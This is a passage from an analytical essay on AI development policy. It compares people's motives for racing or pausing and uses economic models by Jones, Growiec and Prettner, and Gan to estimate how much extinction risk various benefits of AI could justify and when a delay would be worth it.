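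The donors clearly care about AI policy, but we can't tell why from the amounts they gave. Suppose an investment firm owns $20 billion of AI shares, its partners keep a fifth of any profit, and lighter rules would raise the shares' value by 1%. The partners would gain $40 million, so a $25 million donation could easily pay for itself. But someone who sincerely thought slowing AI would lead to deaths might make the same donation. Anthropic's motive for giving $40 million is just as unclear. The donation is less than 0.003% of the company's value, and stricter rules might hurt competitors more than Anthropic.

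### Who chooses to build AI

People who think AI is safe are more likely to take jobs building it. If every engineer who puts the risk above 10% refuses to work for an AI company, its staff will all put the risk at 10% or lower, even if nobody was paid or persuaded to change their mind. For the same reason, staff at an organisation that works to prevent AI catastrophes would agree that the risk is high.

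Selection can also decide whether a dangerous project goes ahead. If ten companies could each build a dangerous system, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Likewise, if ten agencies could each block a safe system, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there would be a 65% chance that the public would lose it.

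But Growiec and Prettner point out that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, who all run AI companies, have put the probability of catastrophe at about 10% to 25% and kept building. Those estimates are at least as high as the typical researcher's in the survey by Grace and colleagues, so optimism doesn't explain why the three build AI. They may believe that someone worse would build it otherwise, or they may be far more willing to take risks than the public is. All three had called for a slowdown by autumn 2026, but nobody had asked the public before they started building.

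People who start large companies have usually taken big gambles and won, so they may be unusually comfortable with risk. In March 2022 Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play it, with some caveats. He was a major donor to AI safety work at the time, so people who want to build AI quickly aren't the only ones willing to take extreme risks.

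### Careers and groups on both sides

Critics of rapid development have interests too. A researcher at an AI safety charity could lose her job if its donors stopped worrying, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a bestseller arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. AI companies tend to pay much more than charities, so the financial incentive is usually to build AI. But a researcher whose friends all fear AI might lose more by becoming an optimist than by turning down a higher salary.

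People can adopt their group's opinion without noticing. In a 2003 study, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed proposed welfare policies to American students. Liberal students favoured a strict policy when he told them Democrats supported it, and conservative students favoured a generous one when he told them Republicans did. Both groups thought the content of the policies had persuaded them.

Most people have little reason to resist this pressure. An engineer in San Francisco will notice no harm from being wrong about AI, because her opinion has almost no effect on whether humanity survives. But disagreeing with her friends about it could make her next dinner with them unpleasant.

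Someone who supports rapid AI development mainly to annoy its critics would lose interest if they stopped reacting. One test for this motive is whether he says the same things in private. People who want to join the winners should change sides when the winners change, so if the midterms change who holds power, those who still support rapid development are probably not just following power.

### Evidence that could separate motive from conviction

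The best evidence that someone holds a belief is that they give up something valuable for it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares, but he didn't know it would when he refused. His choice is strong evidence that he believed his warnings about AI, though he could still be wrong.

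Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to judge. He wrote in September that an extra year or two of alignment work could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, so slower growth could hurt it badly. But a slowdown that applied to everyone might preserve its position among its rivals, and Mowshowitz found nothing in its October filing to suggest that it would slow down alone. Anthropic's decision earlier in 2026 to delay the general release of its most powerful models is better evidence of its motives, because its competitors were free to catch up.

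Another test is whether someone applies an argument when it goes against their interests. If America must beat China to AGI, it should probably deny China advanced chips. Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposes slowing AI down, but in 2025 he called the controls on chip exports to China a failure. An interest in Nvidia's sales would explain both opinions, while the race argument would explain only the first. Huang argues that selling chips to Chinese companies keeps them dependent on American technology, and people can assess that argument without knowing his motives.

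Executives who say the danger is close to zero could show they mean it by accepting legal responsibility for the harm their AI does. If a company agreed to pay for up to $100 billion of harm and put the yearly chance of a disaster that large at 0.01%, it would expect to pay $10 million a year, compared with $1 billion if the chance were 1%. A company that refused might privately think the risk is higher than it says, or fear that courts would blame it for harm it didn't cause.

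## How much risk each reason can justify

Emil scored a stagnant world at 60 out of 100 and Ben scored a future without AGI at 40, but they simply picked those numbers. Economists can do a little better by looking at the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs, which roughly shows how those people weigh money against staying alive. The economists' estimates put wealth, long life and extinction on one scale.

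### Wealth and long life in Jones's model

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from a typical American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. He imagines a planner who adds up everyone's well-being and has to choose between using advanced AI now and never using it. Using it carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. The highest chance the planner should accept is

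risk ceiling = 1 − U(g₀, m₀) ÷ U(g₁, m₁).

U is total well-being from now on, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and m is the yearly death rate. A 0 marks a world without AI, and a 1 marks a world in which AI works.

When γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, a year of life at consumption c is worth 7 − 1 ÷ c. Total well-being per person alive today is then

U = 7 ÷ (0.01 + m) − 1 ÷ (0.01 + m + g),

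where 0.01 is the yearly discount rate after allowing for births. Without AI, Jones assumes 2% growth and a 1% death rate, so U is 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.04, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, U rises to 341.7 and the ceiling is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, U rises to 458 and the ceiling to 29%.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth at once | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
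|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Wealth does so little in the lower rows because each further gain adds much less than the one before. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 6 today, 6.5 to someone twice as rich, 6.9 to someone ten times as rich, and never more than 7. Extra years don't run into that limit. Halving the death rate doubles the average lifespan in the model from 100 years to 200, and the second century is as enjoyable as the first. If AI halved the death rate and did nothing for growth, the highest risk it could justify would still be 26%.

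If growth stops completely without AI, U in the same formula falls from 325 to 300, which raises the ceiling against 10% growth only from 4.9% to 12%. To justify his 40%, Emil needs a γ close to 1, or he has to argue that stagnation brings something worse than lower incomes, such as war.

Poorer people should accept more risk for growth. With γ at 2, the ceiling is 10% for someone who consumes half the American average and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice the average. That assumes the poorer person's income grows as fast as everyone else's.

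In a simpler model, Jones lets the planner decide how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year. If γ is 1 and each year carries a 1% chance of extinction, the planner runs it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner should never run it. Nobody can estimate the danger of AI precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%, so the model is close to useless as a guide when γ is 1. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

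Concern for future generations can raise or lower the ceiling on acceptable risk. When Jones discounts the future less, the ceiling for infinite wealth alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a γ of 2, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the ceiling from 30% to 91%. Every later generation then lives longer too, and the population grows faster because the birth rate stays the same.

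The 91% figure comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people wait a year, nearly all of those future generations still get their longer lives. Under the same assumptions, a one-year delay is worth it if it removes about half a percentage point of extinction risk.

Jones's model, like Bostrom's simplest one, treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though he notes that many people feel otherwise. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) offers a reason for that feeling. People can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but not if everyone dies. Anyone who cares about having descendants should set a lower ceiling on risk than Jones's.

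### Why Growiec and Prettner's ceiling is so low

Growiec and Prettner use a similar planner and get a far more cautious answer. They assume that a fully automated economy would grow by 30% a year instead of 1.75%, and they discount the future at 3%. With γ at 1, their planner accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With γ at 1.5, which they consider realistic, the ceiling is 0.28%. (One sentence in the April 2026 version has 0.0028%, but the table behind it gives a probability of 0.0028, and the discussion of the results says 0.28%.)

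Most of the difference from Jones comes from the value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a bare minimum, at which being alive is worth no more than being dead. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If people consume about $47,000 a year, that would mean a person could survive on about one dollar a year.

With γ at 1, a year of life is worth ln(47,000), or about 10.8, years of consumption, which isn't far from Jones's 6. With γ at 1.5, it is worth 2 × (√47,000 − 1), or about 432. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million per year of life, roughly 70 times the usual estimate. A planner who values life that highly will refuse almost any gamble that puts lives at risk.

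If a year of life is worth 6 in their model instead, the ceiling at a γ of 1.5 is about 16%. If the minimum is $1,000 a year instead of one dollar, the ceiling is about 9%. The 0.28% comes mostly from how they set the minimum, so it is weak support for slowing AI down. Jones's 6 may also not apply to large risks, because it comes from studies of small ones, such as taking a slightly more dangerous job. People may want far more compensation per unit of risk before they accept a one-in-ten chance of dying.

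Growiec and Prettner also ask how soon their planner would accept extinction if it were certain. With γ at 1, the planner would accept it 42 years after AI takes over, in return for 30% growth until then. With γ at 1.5, the planner would accept it only if it were at least 196 years away. Few parents of young children would accept extinction in 42 years on those terms, which is a reason to doubt that a γ of 1 with 3% discounting describes what people want.

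Under the same assumptions, even the planner who would accept up to a 45% risk would delay AI by about eight years if doing so completely removed a 10% risk.

### The price of a year's delay

About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of humanity. If AI would end all those deaths on the day it arrived, 0.75% of people would die during a one-year delay. Launching a year earlier with an extra 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk would kill the same number on average. On the person-affecting view, a one-year delay therefore breaks even if it removes about 0.75 points of risk. The break-even figure is lower if the launch is still dangerous after the wait, because some of those who died waiting would have died in the launch anyway. With a remaining risk of 20%, the figure is 0.6 points.

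The break-even point is lower still, at 0.19 percentage points, if AI gives those 62 million people only ten more years each. That is 620 million years of life in total, while extinction would take about 40 years from each of eight billion people.

The same calculation works for the other benefits. The table shows how many percentage points of extinction risk a one-year delay would have to remove to be worthwhile, assuming little risk remained afterwards.

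| What arrives a year later | Risk the delay must remove |
|---|---|
| Better everyday tools, at Anna's valuation | 0.15 points |
| 10% growth (Jones, γ = 2) | 0.19 points |
| Ten more years for each person who would have died | 0.19 points |
| 10% growth and half the death rate (Jones, γ = 2) | 0.64 points |
| An end to all deaths | 0.75 points |
| 30% growth (Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1) | 1.3 points |

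The largest loss from a year's delay is about nine times the smallest. The risk ceilings in earlier sections varied much more, from 1% for Anna to 97% in Bostrom's simplest model of life extension. Fiona and Gina don't fit in the table because what they lose from a year's delay depends on how China, or whoever enforces the delay, uses that year.

Matthew Barnett's examples are consistent with any of these figures. He would delay AI by a year to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would not delay it by ten years to lower the risk by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. (At today's rate, it would be about 620 million.) So the smallest reduction in risk that he thinks would justify a year's delay is somewhere between 0.1 and 10 points.

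Other people would delay AI for a smaller reduction in risk. In the comments on *Winning the power to lose* (Katja Grace, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that he would delay AI by a year to remove 0.1 points of existential risk. His figure allows for the chance that war or worse government makes AI more dangerous during the delay. If the only harm from waiting were the deaths in that year, he would do it for 0.002 points. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Grace's post appeared, guessed that societies would settle on a threshold of about 0.01 points. Barnett thought that the common-sense threshold was closer to one point, since people spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. Greenblatt replied that people also spend little on slowing ageing and care more about children living full lives than about the old living longer.

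### Whether a delay makes AI safer

Even a delay that does little harm is wasteful if it removes no risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) distinguishes two dangers. The danger of having a powerful model in use adds up month by month, like that of a nuclear stockpile. The danger of building a stronger model is more like that of a single risky experiment. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and reduces the second only if researchers use the time to make the next model safer.

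Suppose, for illustration, that the models in use carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each month and that moving to the next step up carries a 10% risk. A year's pause adds about 1.2 percentage points of risk, so it lowers the total only if safety research brings the 10% below 8.8%.

Whether it can do so depends on how productive the research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed would take AI from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A lab that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger about every three months. In one plan, the lab spends up to a year on safety first and then develops AI at the usual pace. This cuts the risk to 8%, even if the research is considerably less productive than Gan's central figure, and customers lose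 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

A gain of 67 percentage points would justify a year's delay on any of the figures in the table above. But the 75% and the speed of safety research are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that is unusually worried about AI. Someone who starts from Barnett's estimate that AI has a 4% chance of causing extinction within 30 years can gain at most four points from any delay.

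Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. One is that chips pile up while nobody is allowed to train a stronger model. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a lab that resumes work after two years has 16 times as much. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the lab would advance four times as fast as before the pause. People would have less time to notice problems and less experience with models of intermediate ability.

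The extra chips could also make the restart safer. Gan points out that a lab starting a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It could give the rest to safety research, but someone would have to require that, so a pause that simply expires is riskier than one with rules for the restart.

Growing computing power also makes cheating easier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which a follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start, but less than six after both sides have kept the agreement for two years. Inspectors then have about half as long to detect a violation, so an agreement that works at first can become unsafe even if nobody has cheated. The model supports a review no later than about 19 months into the pause, or about 25 if the countries match each other's safety research.

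Work could also move to less careful developers. Suppose a pause lets a careful lab cut its risk from 20% to 15%, but a careless lab with a risk of 30% might finish first. If there is a one-in-three chance of that, the overall risk is still 20%. A pause that covers only the most cautious companies or countries could easily increase the risk.

Some of the other problems on Bostrom's list are political. If a pause comes too early and nothing seems to have been wrong, people may refuse a later pause that is needed. Rules written in a hurry may burden companies with paperwork that doesn't improve safety. A recession might turn groups against each other, and a campaign for a pause could persuade generals that AI is worth racing for. Bostrom gives no probabilities, and several of the problems can't all happen together, since a pause can't both collapse immediately and last forever. These problems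 are better arguments about how and when to pause than against pausing at all.

Barnett's view that AI becomes safer mainly through use is a more basic objection, since it implies that researchers would learn little during a pause. Greenblatt's preferred pause would partly address this, because people would keep using AI and building products with it. He would wait until AI can do all the work of safety research, then stop making it more capable. He thinks a two-year pause of this kind would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a half, or perhaps a third.

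At Barnett's 4%, halving the risk would remove two points. Two years of delay cost about 1.5 points even if AI would end every death, so by that measure Barnett should accept the pause. If it cut the risk by only a third, it would remove 1.3 points and he could narrowly refuse. (Greenblatt was talking about takeover, which might not kill everyone, so the comparison is rough.)

### The reasons side by side

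The risk ceilings in the next table come mostly from the invented scores in earlier sections. They illustrate how each argument works and don't measure how much risk real people would accept.

| Reason | Value at stake | Belief it depends on | Risk ceiling | What should change its holder's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful tools (Anna) | Time and money | AGI will never come | 1% | Good evidence that AGI is near |
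| Worrying later (Carla) | Progress in the meantime | A warning will come early enough | None of its own, since the belief only lowers her estimate of the risk | Warnings that come too late to act on |
| Faith in technology (Dina) | AI's benefits five years sooner | People will correct AI's harms in time | 5.8% against a five-year delay | Serious failures that developers are slow to notice |
| Stagnation (Emil) | Growth and stability | The economy will fade without AGI | 10% to 40%, or about 17% to 18% against a ten-year delay | Steady growth without AGI, or a pause with a firm end date |
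| Rivalry (Fiona) | Which country leads | China will race whatever America does | 10% if both countries hold back, nearly 100% if China races and its AI is just as dangerous | An agreement that inspectors can check |
| Tyranny (Gina) | Political freedom | Stopping AI is likelier to bring tyranny than building it | 0% to 50% | Evidence that AI makes coups easier |
| Longer life (Ben) | Decades or centuries of life | Only AGI will cure ageing in time | 60%, or 97% in Bostrom's simplest model | A treatment for ageing that doesn't need AGI |
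| Replacement (Hugo) | A civilisation of machines | Machines that had killed everyone would build a good future | 10% to no limit | Evidence that the machines would feel nothing, or suffer |
| Money and status (Ivan) | His own wealth and fame | His company can win | 33%, compared with 10% for Julia, who has no stake | Having to pay for the harm his AI does |

Anna's and Dina's reasons justify only a small risk, so they need to be right that the danger is small. Fiona's, Ben's and Hugo's reasons can justify a large risk, but each depends on a belief that is harder to support. A person can use one of these reasons only if they hold the belief behind it, so someone who expects only better software from AI can't cite Ben's reason to justify a 60% risk.

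### Facts or values

Grace argued that most of the dispute is about facts, because nearly everyone wants a good future and nobody wants to die. She compared people who win the fight over AI policy to a dog that slips its lead and runs into the road, which will be glad it escaped only if it was right about the traffic. If AI turns out to be deadly, the people who argued for speed will die along with everyone else.

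Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that some people would take a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of a wonderful future, while others would refuse even a 10% chance of extinction. Barnett said that his own disagreements with the safety camp were often about values, such as how bad it is to let ageing parents die waiting for a cure and how bad it would be if AI didn't share human aims. Another reader imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with a drug that has a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of letting her live to 200. The drug would raise the girl's life expectancy, but her mother would still be furious, and the two friends could disagree about who gets to decide even if they agreed on the odds.

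Hugo disagrees with Grace about values too, since he doesn't think everyone loses if machines replace humanity. Ivan is also a partial exception, because he gains more than other people if things go well.

The table suggests that Grace is largely right about most of the other reasons. Whether AGI is near, whether China would keep an agreement and whether ageing can be cured without AGI are questions of fact. Later in the same discussion, Barnett himself told Greenblatt that their central disagreement was probably factual, because he doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount.

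People differ in how much a year's delay would have to reduce risk to be worthwhile, from 0.002 percentage points for Greenblatt to about 1.3. Everyone in that range should accept a delay that removed two points of risk and refuse one that removed none, whatever they think about old people, children or economic growth. If the reduction falls within the range, they can agree on every fact and still disagree about the delay because their values differ. For example, if a year's delay removed a tenth of Barnett's 4%, or 0.4 points, Greenblatt should accept it, and someone who expects AI to end all deaths should refuse.
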